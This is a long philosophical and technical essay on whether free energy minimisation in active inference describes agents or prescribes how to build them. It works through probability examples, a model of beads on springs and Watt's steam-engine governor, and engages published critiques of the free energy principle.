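# Active inference and agency: is free energy minimisation a description of agents or a rule for building them?

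## Free energy minimisation and the two readings of it

Active inference is an account of perception and action that treats both as ways of minimising a single quantity, variational free energy. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the underlying idea about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to cells, whole organisms and societies. Researchers also use the name for programs they write to perceive and act using the same mathematics. According to the free energy principle, the most general statement in the field, an observer can model any system that stays distinct from its surroundings as minimising variational free energy.

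Researchers use the same equations to make two claims. On the descriptive reading, systems minimise free energy, or an observer can model them as doing so, whatever they are made of. On the prescriptive reading, agents should minimise free energy, or engineers should build them to do so. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2022) write in the textbook *Active Inference* that certain autonomous systems, simply because they exist, "must" act in ways that "look as if" they lower expected free energy, a score for plans. This sentence suggests both readings, because "must" sounds like a requirement and "look as if" sounds like a description from outside. Separating the two readings takes a little mathematics.

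### Surprisal and the generative model

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes. For example, suppose an animal cannot see food but can sometimes smell it. Food is present with probability 0.5. The animal detects a smell with probability 0.8 if food is present and 0.2 if it is not. Multiplying the probabilities for each case gives joint probabilities of 0.4 for food with a smell, 0.1 for food without a smell, 0.1 for a smell without food, and 0.4 for neither.

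Suppose the animal smells something. The model gives that observation a probability of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The observation's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.5 = 0.693, in units called nats. An event that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and less probable events have higher surprisal.

Surprisal depends on the model as much as on the event. Parr and colleagues imagine a person who thinks the object in front of her is an apple with probability 0.9 and a frog with probability 0.1. In her model, apples jump with probability 0.01 and frogs with probability 0.81. If the object jumps, the surprisal is 2.4 nats. For someone who was already certain it was a frog, the same jump has a surprisal of only 0.2 nats. The psychologist Lundh (2026) points out in a *Book review* of the textbook that the everyday word "surprise" is misleading here, because people often welcome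 a pleasant surprise, whereas surprisal only measures improbability.

### Free energy in the worked example

Now let q(s) stand for a belief about the hidden cause s, here a pair of probabilities for food and no food. The variational free energy of that belief, given an observation o, is

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o,s) ]

where the sum runs over the possible causes. An animal that has smelled something and not changed its mind still has the belief (0.5, 0.5), so

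F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916.

Bayes' rule combines the model and the smell to give the exact posterior, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for food and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for no food. Both ratios inside the logarithms are then 2, so F = ln 2 = 0.693, which equals the surprisal and is the lowest value any belief can give.

| Belief after the smell (food, no food) | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
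|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.721 | 0.028 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.916 | 0.223 |

The reason is a short piece of algebra. The joint probability p(o,s) equals p(o) times the posterior p(s|o). Put that into the formula and the logarithm splits:

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s|o) ]

The surprisal, −ln p(o), does not depend on the belief. The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q matches the posterior. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and a better belief brings it closer to the surprisal.

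Writing F as complexity minus accuracy shows why the undecided animal and the one that becomes certain have the same F, 0.916. Complexity is the divergence of the new belief from the prior. Accuracy is the log probability of what the animal observed, averaged over the new belief. The undecided animal keeps its prior, so its complexity is 0 and its accuracy is −0.916. The certain animal has a complexity of 0.693 because its belief has moved so far from its prior, and an accuracy of −0.223 because food does not always smell.

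When there are only two possible causes, one addition gives the surprisal, so a bound is unnecessary. A model with 100 yes-or-no causes has about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to sum over. Calculating free energy requires only the model and a belief of some manageable form. A program, or perhaps a brain, can lower it step by step without calculating the surprisal.

So far only the belief has changed. The animal can also act to change its observation, but in this model doing so wouldn't lower surprisal, since a smell and the lack of one are equally probable. To make the animal seek food, the modeller has to build the preference into the probabilities. If the modeller raises the prior for food from 0.5 to 0.9, a smell has a surprisal of 0.301 and its absence 1.347, so walking upwind until a smell arrives lowers surprisal.

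Parr and colleagues acknowledge this move, saying that their agents have an "implicit optimism bias". This bias explains why they can define surprise in one place as the negative log probability of an observation and in another as its distance from what the agent prefers. The two definitions agree only if the preferences are already in the model. The bias also has a drawback. An animal with the new prior that smells nothing still gives food a probability of 0.69. Whether that is an error depends on what the prior of 0.9 represents. If it was a forecast, it may be a bad one, but no count of how often food turns up could refute it if it stood for what the animal needs. Planning programs commonly keep preferences separate from forecasts. They have a preference model, a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the agent seeks, and they score plans by expected free energy.

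### The Markov blanket

All of this assumes that there is an animal on one side and a world on the other. The free energy principle draws that boundary with a Markov blanket: the variables that, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent. Write μ for the inside, η for the outside and b for the blanket. Then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

Someone who already knows b learns nothing about the inside by looking at the outside. The simplest case is a chain in which the past affects the future only through the present, so the past adds no information about the future once the present is fully known. In a larger network of dependencies, a variable's blanket consists of the variables it depends on, the variables that depend on it, and the other variables those dependants depend on.

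For the animal, the blanket might be the activity of its scent receptors and muscles, which Parr and colleagues call sensory states and active states. They also add a condition about motion to the statistical definition: neither the inside nor the outside directly drives changes in the other. Food affects the brain only through the receptors, and the brain affects the food only through the muscles.

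Internal and external states can still be correlated. Two pendulums hanging from the ends of a wooden beam synchronise, so the motion of one can be predicted from the motion of the other, although they interact only through the beam. Similarly, each average internal state may correspond to a particular probability distribution over external states, and an observer can then treat the internal state as if it encoded a belief q about the outside. A derivation from statistical physics connects this interpretation to free energy for systems at steady state, where the states keep changing but their probabilities stay constant.

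An investigator can draw a Markov blanket around a brain, around the animal that has it, or around a community of such animals, each inside the next. The blanket need not be a skin or a membrane. The choice of boundary determines what counts as "the system" before anyone computes a free energy.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that the animal minimises free energy may mean any of four things.

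1. The modelling claim: an observer can model the animal as minimising F.
2. The mechanism claim: something inside the animal computes F, or the direction in which F falls, and follows it.
3. The claim about standards: the animal should minimise F, and does worse so far as it fails to.
4. The design claim: engineers who want an agent should build it to minimise F.

The modelling and mechanism claims are descriptive, and the other two are prescriptive.

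The modelling claim is the weakest. It would hold even if the animal were replaced by a device with one rule, which is to go forward when it detects a smell. An observer can write down a prior, a likelihood and a preference under which going forward minimises free energy, and will predict the device correctly, even though the device holds no probabilities. This is as-if inference, behaviour that an observer can model as inference without claiming that the system computes or represents anything. Such models are usually easy to find. Parr and colleagues cite the complete class theorems of statistics, which they summarise as showing that any given pairing of decisions and costs is optimal under some prior belief. An investigator therefore learns little from a good fit unless the modeller fixed the priors beforehand or the model predicted new data better than a rival.

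*Active inference: building a new bridge between control theory and embodied cognitive science* (2019) describes a further step, from using Bayesian statistics to describe biological data to treating living systems as though they did the calculations themselves. Friston and colleagues (2017, *Neural Computation*) took that step for the brain. They derived equations for the activity of neurons from a standard model of decisions, and used them to reproduce many known phenomena, including repetition suppression (a weaker response to a repeated stimulus) and the firing of place cells, which are active when an animal is in a particular place. This is limited evidence for the mechanism claim, because a different algorithm might produce the same results. A sharper test would be to alter the odds in an experiment and check whether the supposed neural belief shifts by the amount the equations predict.

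Free energy can act as a standard because a belief can fail to minimise it. If the animal stays at (0.5, 0.5) after the smell, its free energy is 0.223 nats above the minimum. But this is a mistake only relative to the animal's model, p. Suppose that old nests in its territory smell just like food, so that the smell is no evidence of either. The belief (0.8, 0.2) still minimises F, but it misjudges the world. Parr and colleagues accept this, and call such inference optimal only with respect to the organism's own model and resources. The formula also doesn't determine which preferences belong in p, which is a large part of what anyone would want from a standard for agents.

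De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, defends the design claim on engineering grounds, arguing that one objective could cover perception, learning, planning and control in robots, where engineers now use separate subsystems. He acknowledges that he offers no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. He also makes the modelling claim, writing that under suitable assumptions one can describe systems that keep their structure over time "as if they minimize variational free energy". This does not by itself support the design claim, because if every system that persists fits the description, so does a durable robot that engineers built in some other way.

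None of the four claims entails another. A lookup table with "0.8" written beside "smell" meets the standard without computing anything. A program can compute F accurately while using a very poor model of its surroundings. An engineer who accepts the standard for beliefs may still prefer to approximate it by random sampling if that runs faster on the available hardware.

### Two roads, an architecture and a theory of agency

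Parr and colleagues offer two routes to active inference. Their low road starts with the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who proposed that perception is unconscious inference. It then adds the Bayesian brain hypothesis, which holds that the brain combines prior expectations with sensory evidence by something like Bayes' rule. Exact inference soon becomes intractable, so it is approximated by minimising free energy. Action and planning are treated as further kinds of inference. The result is an account of how a brain might do all this, including which neural signals carry which quantities.

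The high road starts from survival and is supposed to show what living things must do, and why. An organism survives only if it stays within a small fraction of the states open to it, correcting disturbances that would push it out. A fish has to stay in water, for example, and a human body has to stay within a narrow temperature range. If we treat these states as the probable ones, staying alive amounts to keeping surprisal low. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that an organism could lower with the information it has.

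In 2022 Roman Leventov, who writes on theories of agency, argued that much of the confusion about active inference comes from using one name for both an architecture for intelligent agents and a theory of agency. The architecture combines variational inference, planning and control as inference, and preferences expressed as a probability distribution over future observations or hidden states. One judges it against other architectures, such as reinforcement learning (in which an agent learns from reward), on a particular engineering task. A theory of agency is a universal account of the characteristics agents should have. Leventov matches the architecture to the low road and the theory of agency to the high road.

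The match with the low road is loose, because the low road ends in a hypothesis about brains, while a brain and a robot could share the same architecture. The division is still useful. Anyone who accepts the theory of agency must trivially accept that humans conform to it, because humans are agents, but the claim that the human brain has this architecture needs its own evidence. Leventov regards the claim about the brain as philosophical rather than falsifiable. Parr and colleagues hold that it yields testable predictions once someone specifies the generative model, and they seem to be right. For instance, they link dopamine to the precision of beliefs about which plan to follow, which experiments could contradict.

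It is tempting to map Leventov's division onto description and prescription. That does not work, because his theory of agency is itself normative. He takes it to be physical, since it rests on statistical mechanics, and also to set the ideal that agents should strive for. His line crosses the other one:

| | Descriptive | Prescriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference as a theory of agency | An observer can model any agent as minimising F | Any agent should minimise F |
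| Active inference as an architecture | This agent's mechanism computes F | Engineers should build agents that compute F |

Leventov also points out that it is circular to score architectures by how well they conform to the normative theory. No architecture can beat active inference on that test, because active inference and the theory use the same mathematics. A high score therefore gives an engineer no reason to adopt it. Leventov thinks a different architecture may do better if the engineer wants something more, such as a say in where an agent's preferences come from.

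The word "agent" is also used inconsistently. Parr and colleagues apply it to any adaptive system that samples its surroundings so as to minimise variational free energy, apparently including viruses. A few lines later they reserve "at least a primitive form of agency" for systems whose models extend into the future and let them choose among plans. In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg distinguishes three philosophical interpretations of the free energy principle: a Helmholtzian one, a cybernetic one, and an enactive one that centres on the possibilities for action an environment offers. He argues that each leads to a different understanding of agency.

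### The word "normative"

Parr and colleagues call their approach normative throughout, in at least four senses. Sometimes they mean that it starts from first principles, where other models start from data, and sometimes that it characterises Bayes-optimal behaviour. They call the high road normative because it concerns what organisms must do to survive. Elsewhere they contrast a normative principle, which specifies what the brain minimises, with a process theory, which specifies how. Of these senses, only Bayes-optimality is plainly a standard that an agent might fail to meet. Mechanics also starts from first principles, but it describes how planets move and does not set a standard for them.

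A further sense comes from the theory of rational belief. De Vries relies on Richard Cox's 1946 result that anyone whose degrees of belief satisfy a few modest consistency requirements must update them by the sum and product rules of probability. This is a norm for anyone who accepts the requirements. It covers exact Bayesian updating, but it does not by itself justify choosing free energy over other approximations, and it does not address what an agent should prefer.

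The textbook draws its own distinction between a "descriptive" side of inference, in which a model accounts for the agent's sensations, and a "prescriptive" side, in which the agent brings about the sensations it prefers. Lundh welcomes the passage as a sign that values do not reduce to beliefs. But both sides belong to the model that someone attributes to the agent. An observer could attribute such a model, including its preferences, to a bacterium and still be making a purely descriptive claim.

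Parr and colleagues write that an organism's comfort zone "stipulatively defines" the states that something has to be in to be that thing. A human who leaves the zone for good has become something else, such as a corpse. On this reading, no organism can break the "must" of survival and remain the same organism. The animal with its unrevised belief fell short by 0.223 nats and was still an animal. Here the definition rules out falling short, so the "must" only describes whatever persists, which need not be alive.

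## Three beads on springs: as-if inference in an inert object

Free energy minimisation is supposed to describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings, so it should describe something with no mind, no metabolism and hardly any parts. This section uses three beads on a line as an example. The example is invented, not taken from the free energy literature, and is small enough for a reader to check each step of the derivation by hand.

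Four equal springs connect, in order, the left wall, bead x, bead b, bead s and the right wall. The beads sit in a warm, syrupy liquid whose molecules keep jostling them. The letters also stand for how far each bead is from its resting place. Bead x represents the outside world, s represents the inside of the "system", and b is the blanket between them.

### From springs to a steady state

The derivation that de Vries sets out for engineers begins with Langevin dynamics, in which a fixed rule and random noise together determine how a state changes:

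ż = f(z) + ω

Here z is the state of the system and its surroundings taken together, f is the flow (the velocity that the rule assigns to each state), and ω is Gaussian noise whose strength depends on a matrix Γ. In a thick liquid, a bead's velocity is proportional to the force on it. With units in which the spring stiffness, the temperature and the drag all equal 1, the beads obey

dx/dt = b − 2x + noise

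db/dt = x + s − 2b + noise

ds/dt = b − 2s + noise

The factor of 2 appears because two springs hold each bead.

The next assumption is a steady state. Critics doubt that a living thing ever has one, but the beads certainly do. Once they have settled, a photograph taken at a random moment shows positions drawn from a fixed Gaussian distribution. Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, has rows and columns in the order x, b, s:

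```
 2   −1    0
−1    2   −1
 0   −1    2
```

Inverting the matrix gives the outer beads a variance of 0.75 each and the middle bead a variance of 1. The correlation between x and s is 1/3.

Given noisy dynamics and a steady state p(z), one can split the flow into two parts:

f(z) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(z)

The term ∇ ln p points in the direction in which log probability increases fastest. The dissipative (Γ) part moves the state towards more probable regions, offsetting the spread caused by noise. The solenoidal (Q) part moves the state along contours of equal probability and leaves the distribution unchanged. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) compare this solenoidal motion to the orbits of heavenly bodies.

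For the beads, Q is zero, because each spring pulls equally hard on both its ends. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, note that a linear system with such symmetric coupling settles into thermodynamic equilibrium. The beads are therefore a limiting case, since the free energy literature is mostly about systems with energy flowing through them. Martinez-Saito (2025), in *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter*, argues that whatever persists at equilibrium needs no memory or model of its environment.

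### The blanket and the step to belief

The last assumption is that there is a Markov blanket. For Gaussian variables, a zero in the precision matrix means that two variables are independent given the others. The matrix above has a zero for x and s, so b is a Markov blanket between the outer beads, which are correlated only through b.

De Vries can then average over the outside and write the flow using only states on the system's own side. For bead s, this gives

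ds/dt = −∂/∂s [ −ln p(b, s) ] + noise

The derivative is b − 2s, the pull of the two springs. The quantity in brackets is a surprisal, so bead s drifts towards less surprising positions. This is spring mechanics in statistical notation. Even Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), who defend the free energy principle, say in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* that one can write the motion this way without the principle.

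Nothing so far involves a belief, but an observer can define one. Over all the moments when b has a particular value, x has mean b/2 and variance 1/2. The mean of s over those moments, written ŝ, is also b/2. The observer can therefore define q(x) as a Gaussian with mean ŝ and variance 1/2, which equals the exact posterior for x whatever the value of b. If b is 2, then ŝ is 1, and the belief is that x is near 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In this sense the average of s "encodes" a belief about x, and the free energy of that belief is minimal.

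The step from internal states to beliefs is an interpretation. De Vries grants that it is "not forced by the dynamics themselves", since the equations of motion are complete without it. He adds that the map from states to beliefs is not unique, and that choosing one for an artificial agent is a design decision. Ramstead and colleagues stipulate that the divergence between q and the posterior vanishes, and describe the result as "a deflationary account of intelligence through an inflationary mathematical technique".

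The chain is the same from either end, so the argument also works in reverse. The average of x equally encodes a belief about s, and each end bead is "inferring" the other. Ramstead and colleagues accept this kind of symmetry and say that subsystems on either side of a blanket track each other's statistics.

Friston and colleagues find the same structure in a mercury thermometer. The surrounding temperature is the external state, the mercury's temperature is the sensory state, its volume is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. One can describe the thermometer as a physical system responding to forces or as a device inferring the temperature. People read something like a belief from it, although someone first had to mark the scale on the glass.

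### On average and at a given moment

The match between ŝ and the posterior concerns an average. At any one moment, thermal noise typically puts bead s about 0.7 away from ŝ. Suppose an observer instead builds the belief from the bead's actual position and keeps its variance at 1/2. The belief's excess free energy over the surprisal is then the squared distance between its centre and b/2. Averaging that over the steady state gives the following.

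| Centre of the belief about x | Average excess free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| ŝ, the average of s given b | 0 |
| One third of the actual position of s | 0.17 |
| Always zero | 0.25 |
| The actual position of s | 0.5 |

Using the position of s unchanged as the belief about x is worse than holding a fixed belief. Shrinking the position towards zero helps because x and s are somewhat correlated, but no rule that uses only the current position of s can reduce the excess to zero.

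Friston and colleagues say that in the general case, too, the interpretation as inference emerges "only in expectation—or on average". They call this unremarkable, because neuroscientists routinely average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. Their demonstration uses a simulated cluster of macromolecules. They looked for the combinations of internal and external states that varied together most strongly, then fitted a fifth-order polynomial to predict the outer molecules' movement from the inner molecules' electrochemical states. The inner molecules then appear to infer what the outer ones are doing, but the investigators fitted the polynomial that links them.

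In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) question how far the internal states, as opposed to the blanket, can be said to encode anything, because the average internal state is a function of the blanket alone. In the beads, that average is b/2, which can be calculated from b without knowing where s is. The comparison with brain recordings does not answer this objection. Experimenters average brain responses because they think something similar happened on every trial and noise obscured it, whereas averaging the position of bead s recovers only the pull of b.

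### Two definitions of a blanket

Biehl and colleagues mainly criticise the derivation Friston published in 2013. They found that the literature used two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first concerns influence, and requires that the external states do not appear in the equations of motion of the internal and active states, and that the internal states do not appear in those of the external and sensory states. The second is the statistical definition, applied to the steady state. They proved by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

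The definitions no longer agree if x still pulls b but b no longer pulls x, so that dx/dt = −2x + noise. No ordinary spring behaves like this, and sustaining it would take a supply of energy, but one-way influence is common in living things. For example, light from a lamp changes the chemistry of the eye without the eye's chemistry changing the lamp. Beads x and s still do not appear in each other's equations, yet in the new steady state, among moments at which b has the same value, they have a correlation of about −0.07. The present position of b no longer screens off x from s, because s retains some trace of b's earlier positions, which carry extra information about x.

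The map from inside to outside still exists after the change. The average of x given b is now 4/11 of the average of s given b, so an observer can still calculate one from the other. Aguilera and colleagues show that such maps exist in many linear systems, with or without a blanket. Finding that the inside "encodes" the outside is therefore no evidence that a statistical boundary separates them.

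Biehl and colleagues also found a fault in the free energy lemma, which was meant to take the argument from surprisal to free energy. In the 2013 version, the belief depends on the actual internal state, and the internal state drifts exactly down the slope of free energy. Free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, so if the drift already follows the slope of surprisal, the divergence cannot change as the internal state moves. In the original three beads, the only beliefs that meet this condition have a mean that does not depend on s, which defeats the purpose. Biehl and colleagues also constructed other systems in which no suitable belief exists, and showed that a belief satisfying the lemma can be arbitrarily far from the true posterior.

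In their reply, Friston and colleagues accept that early versions left out necessary conditions. They say the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, which means that no state is influenced by all the others. Certain circulating flows across the blanket must then be absent. They also argue that the distance between belief and posterior does not matter if it is constant, because adding a constant to free energy leaves its slopes unchanged, but they concede that nothing guarantees a constant distance. They conclude that the principle is "not claiming that self-organisation to steady-state minimizes variational free energy". The claim is that one can always read such self-organisation as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference".

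For the beads, if the observer centres the belief on the actual position of s, the slope of free energy with respect to s is exactly twice the slope of surprisal. The bead therefore drifts in the right direction, but at half the rate that the free energy slope would give it. That is a reasonable approximation, and Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples do not apply to the newer version based on averages. But the reply protects the principle by weakening it to an approximation of an approximation, and it is hard to imagine an observation of a settled system that would contradict that.

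Biehl and colleagues exempt from their criticisms work that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. This matters for the prescriptive reading, because an engineer who writes a program to minimise free energy does not need the lemma; the program is written to descend the free energy gradient.

### Which systems meet the conditions

Three beads are too few for the full derivation, which divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not drive, and active states, which the outside does not drive. Both outer beads drive b, so it is neither. Adding a fourth bead formally solves this. In the chain x, b₁, b₂, s, the bead b₁ counts as sensory and b₂ as active, but b₁ has no direct effect on the inside and b₂ has none on the outside. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names "sensory" and "active" still mean much in such a chain. Friston and colleagues accept the arrangement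 and think it may be widespread where influences act over short distances. They use it to picture a bacillus, with the cell's surface as sensory and the protein filaments beneath it as active.

Aguilera and colleagues examined how common suitable systems are in the simplest class that could include organisms, linear systems with noise and weak couplings. They expanded the steady state in powers of the coupling strength and checked whether the blanket appeared and whether circulation across it vanished. In general, neither happened. Both requirements held together only in a narrow range of cases, where the parts of the sensorimotor loop act on each other symmetrically. In those cases, energy can keep a part of the loop away from equilibrium internally, but the exchange between the system and its environment has to be symmetric. They consider this unlike living things, which depend on asymmetric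 exchanges of matter and energy.

The beads are close to a best case for the free energy principle. Ordinary springs make every interaction symmetric, so the Markov blanket is exact and no circulation crosses it. The principle grew out of a theory of the brain, yet it fits these inert beads more closely than it fits most linear models of an organism in its surroundings.

Their second criticism, which would apply even to systems that meet the conditions, is that a bead's average motion can differ from the motion of its average position. At a given b, the average drift of bead s is b − 2(b/2), which is zero. The free energy slope at ŝ is also zero, which implies that ŝ stays still. But ŝ equals b/2, so it moves whenever b does. The slope describes what the springs do on average across separate occasions with the same b, and leaves out how one moment leads to the next.

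Aguilera and colleagues simulated this in small four-part loops. They compared the true most likely external state with a quantity driven by the average flow, which the derivation ties to free energy. Only the second drifted like a random walk. The two still diverged in a case chosen to favour the theory, with a hundredth of the noise and no influence of the blanket on external states. As a counterexample to the weaker claim, that systems follow free energy only on average, they give a two-variable system that spirals in towards a resting point while its average flow, taken at fixed values of the blanket, points away from it.

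Defenders of the principle conceded some of this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state of a system moves, though they think the critics misread surprisal and free energy, particularly their slopes and minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations "largely correct" at two points but denies that they are fatal. He holds that the version of the principle based on states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version based on paths, meaning whole histories of a system, would restore the principle's explanatory power. He may be right, but the derivation above is based on states, so it cannot support the claim that the principle describes every system that persists.

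### Whether the blanket is a real boundary

Even if the conditions hold, there is a separate question of whether a Markov blanket is a real boundary. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a feature of statistical models, where a variable's blanket is a set of other variables that are enough to predict it. Writers on free energy treat the blanket as the edge of a thing, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor Is Naked*, call the first kind "Pearl blankets" and the second "Friston blankets". They argue that the free energy literature turns a statistical tool into a real boundary, and that the mathematics of the tool does not justify the change.

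In a chain of a hundred beads strung between the walls, each of the ninety-eight beads between the two end ones is a Markov blanket separating the beads on its left from those on its right. The statistics give no reason to prefer one of these boundaries to another. Saying that the chain contains an object with an edge therefore requires some further criterion, such as which beads move together or what a person wants to use it for.

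Ramstead and colleagues answer the related accusation that the principle confuses the map with the territory. They say the inference is only as-if, "a useful explanatory fiction" that replaces the explicit dynamics. This is clear and seems right about inference in the beads, but it is a weaker defence of the boundary. They apply the principle to anything around which one can draw a blanket, so the modeller decides where to draw it. Yet in the same paper they write that a particle that stops modelling its environment in a given way must have ceased to exist as the thing it was. If the modelling is the scientist's fiction, it is odd for the particle's existence to depend on it.

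One way to avoid the physical assumptions is to start from data. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) describes an algorithm that does this, published by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead in 2025. It takes recordings of many small components and fits a linear model with hidden variables for an outside, a blanket and an inside. Some of the model's coefficients are fixed at zero so that the inside and outside cannot directly influence each other. The algorithm assigns each component to one of the three groups, estimates the hidden variables and the model's parameters, and repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. The fit does not require the object to be at a steady state.

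The scientist's computer minimises variational free energy when it runs the algorithm, since the algorithm's measure of fit is free energy with the sign reversed. The object itself does not have to minimise it. The zeros are in the equations of motion, so the algorithm looks for a blanket in the sense of influence. Biehl and colleagues' first result shows that such a blanket does not guarantee independence at the steady state.

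Possati, who is sympathetic to the principle, distinguishes the mathematical, physical and algorithmic senses of a blanket, and says his technical results need only the mathematical and algorithmic ones. The physical sense explains why he treats the result as a surface, such as the wall, rim and handle of a cup. His extension of the algorithm adds requirements for what an object should do. These requirements largely determine which boundary the algorithm finds when the recordings are weak, and determine it completely when the recordings contain no information. This is a sensible way to design a cup, but it also suggests that a blanket found this way can partly reflect what somebody wants from the object.

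### Kinds of particle

If every blanketed thing can be described as inferring, the description cannot by itself pick out agents. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), by Friston and several collaborators, addresses this by classifying blanketed things, which it calls "particles", as dissipative or conservative, inert or active, and ordinary or strange. In a strange particle, the active states do not act directly on the internal states. The particle's actions are then hidden from its internal states, much as external events are, so an observer can describe the particle as inferring what it is doing from the sensory consequences. The paper associates apparent agency with strange particles.

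The beads are dissipative, since noise acts on all of them, and they have no active states, so they are inert. Martinez-Saito's older division gives a similar answer. It matches "mere" active inference to non-autonomous entities and "adaptive" active inference to autonomous ones, and compares that contrast to the one between entities at equilibrium and entities away from it.

Sorting particles this way keeps springs and thermometers from counting as agents, but it does so by the pattern of influences, and very simple systems can have the required pattern. Take four quantities in a ring, each driving only the next: active drives external, external drives sensory, sensory drives internal, and internal drives active. The active quantity has no direct effect on the internal one, as strangeness requires. A given ring may or may not also have the necessary blanket, but nobody would call it an agent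 just because of how its parts influence each other. Strangeness may be necessary for the sort of agency that Friston and his collaborators have in mind. It looks too weak to be sufficient, unless "agency" again means only that an observer can describe the thing that way.

### Whether the beads are an agent

On the descriptive reading, an observer can model bead s as holding beliefs about x and reducing free energy, as long as the claim is about averages. If that is enough for agency, then s and x are both agents, and each is the other's environment. Few people who use the descriptive reading would want this conclusion, and they need not accept it. The looser definition of an agent in *Active Inference* requires an adaptive system that samples its surroundings, and the beads neither adapt nor sample. The stricter definition requires a choice among plans, which the beads don't make.

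An observer also learns nothing new about the beads from this description. Stiffness, temperature and drag already predict their positions and motion, and the generative model was derived from those same quantities. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, an invented critic makes the familiar complaint that a principle covering everything from bacteria to candle flames loses its empirical content. This complaint is fair for the beads but less fair for the principle in general, since the one-way version of the beads fails the blanket condition and the state-based derivation does not cover it.

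The prescriptive reading barely applies to the beads. If bead s's momentary position is treated as a belief, free energy is on average half a nat above its minimum, but this is not an error because the bead has no task. An engineer who wanted to estimate x would also have no reason to attach bead s, since measuring b and halving it gives the best estimate available from b, without the noise in s.

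Friston and colleagues do move from description to design. They call the derivation in itself "just a theoretical exercise" and find it more interesting to write down a generative model and engineer a system to follow it. They again use the example of a thermometer, which they say one would build by starting with a generative model and performing a gradient descent on its free energy. Instrument makers built good thermometers long before anyone had written down a variational free energy, so this method is at most one option among several. A thermometer can be good or bad at its job because people want to know the temperature and can check it against another instrument. That standard comes from how people use the thermometer, not from the derivation from noisy dynamics and a steady state.

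## A steam-engine governor: one machine under two descriptions

Unlike the beads, a steam-engine governor has a task. James Watt designed it to keep an engine turning at a steady speed, which it does by adjusting a valve. Engineers explain it with ordinary mechanics, but it can also be described as an active inference system, so it is a good case for asking what the second description adds.

### How the governor works

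The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two metal balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then closes the steam valve and the engine slows. When it slows too much, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

Let ψ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the flywheel. Then

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

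where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes in speed), k is a constant for how strongly the steam drives the engine, and G is the load, the resistance of whatever the engine is driving. The speed is steady when the two terms on the right are equal, at an angle ψ₀ with cos ψ₀ = G/k. The mechanics of the balls also make ω² proportional to 1/cos ψ₀ at that point.

Suppose the load is half of k, so the arms settle at 60°. If the mill owner connects more machinery and the load rises to 0.6 of k, the arms settle at 53° and the engine runs about 9% slower. The governor reduces changes in speed but doesn't eliminate them.

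In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something without representing it. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes how he contrasted Watt's governor with a computational one, which would measure the flywheel's speed and then work through explicit steps to a valve setting. Watt's governor works without such steps, through parts that push and pull on one another.

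### The same machine as an active inference system

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, chose the governor because of this history. They start with a generative model of the engine as if from the governor's side:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine that supposedly produces the arm angle, x′ is its rate of change, z and w are Gaussian noise, and α sets how quickly x returns to ψ₀. If μ is the current estimate of x, the free energy, leaving out a constant, is

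F = ½ [ π_z (ψ − μ)² + π_w (μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² ]

The weights π_z and π_w are precisions, the inverses of the two noise variances. The parts of the machine then take the following roles.

| Role in active inference | In the governor |
|---|---|
| Observation | The arm angle, ψ |
| Belief | The estimate μ of the engine's hidden state |
| Prediction error | The difference ψ − μ |
| Action | The opening of the valve |
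| Goal | The angle ψ₀ at which steam and load balance |

Perception lowers F by changing μ, and action lowers it by changing ψ. Getting from here to the engine's real behaviour takes two assumptions.

Baltieri and colleagues first make α very large. If both precisions are 1, the arms are at 62° and ψ₀ is 60°, the estimate settles at 61° when α = 1, halfway between the observation and ψ₀. When α = 10, it settles at 60.02°. When α is very large, the estimate stays at ψ₀ whatever the observation, so only action can reduce the prediction error.

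They then choose the remaining constants, setting π_z equal to k/I and the effect of action on the arm angle equal to sin ψ₀. The result is

da/dt = −sin ψ₀ (k/I)(ψ − ψ₀)

which is the mechanical equation for small changes in the engine's speed.

The match is exact, but they chose the constants to produce it. As a result, a heavier flywheel counts as a noisier measurement of the arms' angle, although nothing about the flywheel makes the angle harder to measure. They also describe the action *a* as the valve opening, but in the final equation *a* changes exactly as the flywheel's speed does.

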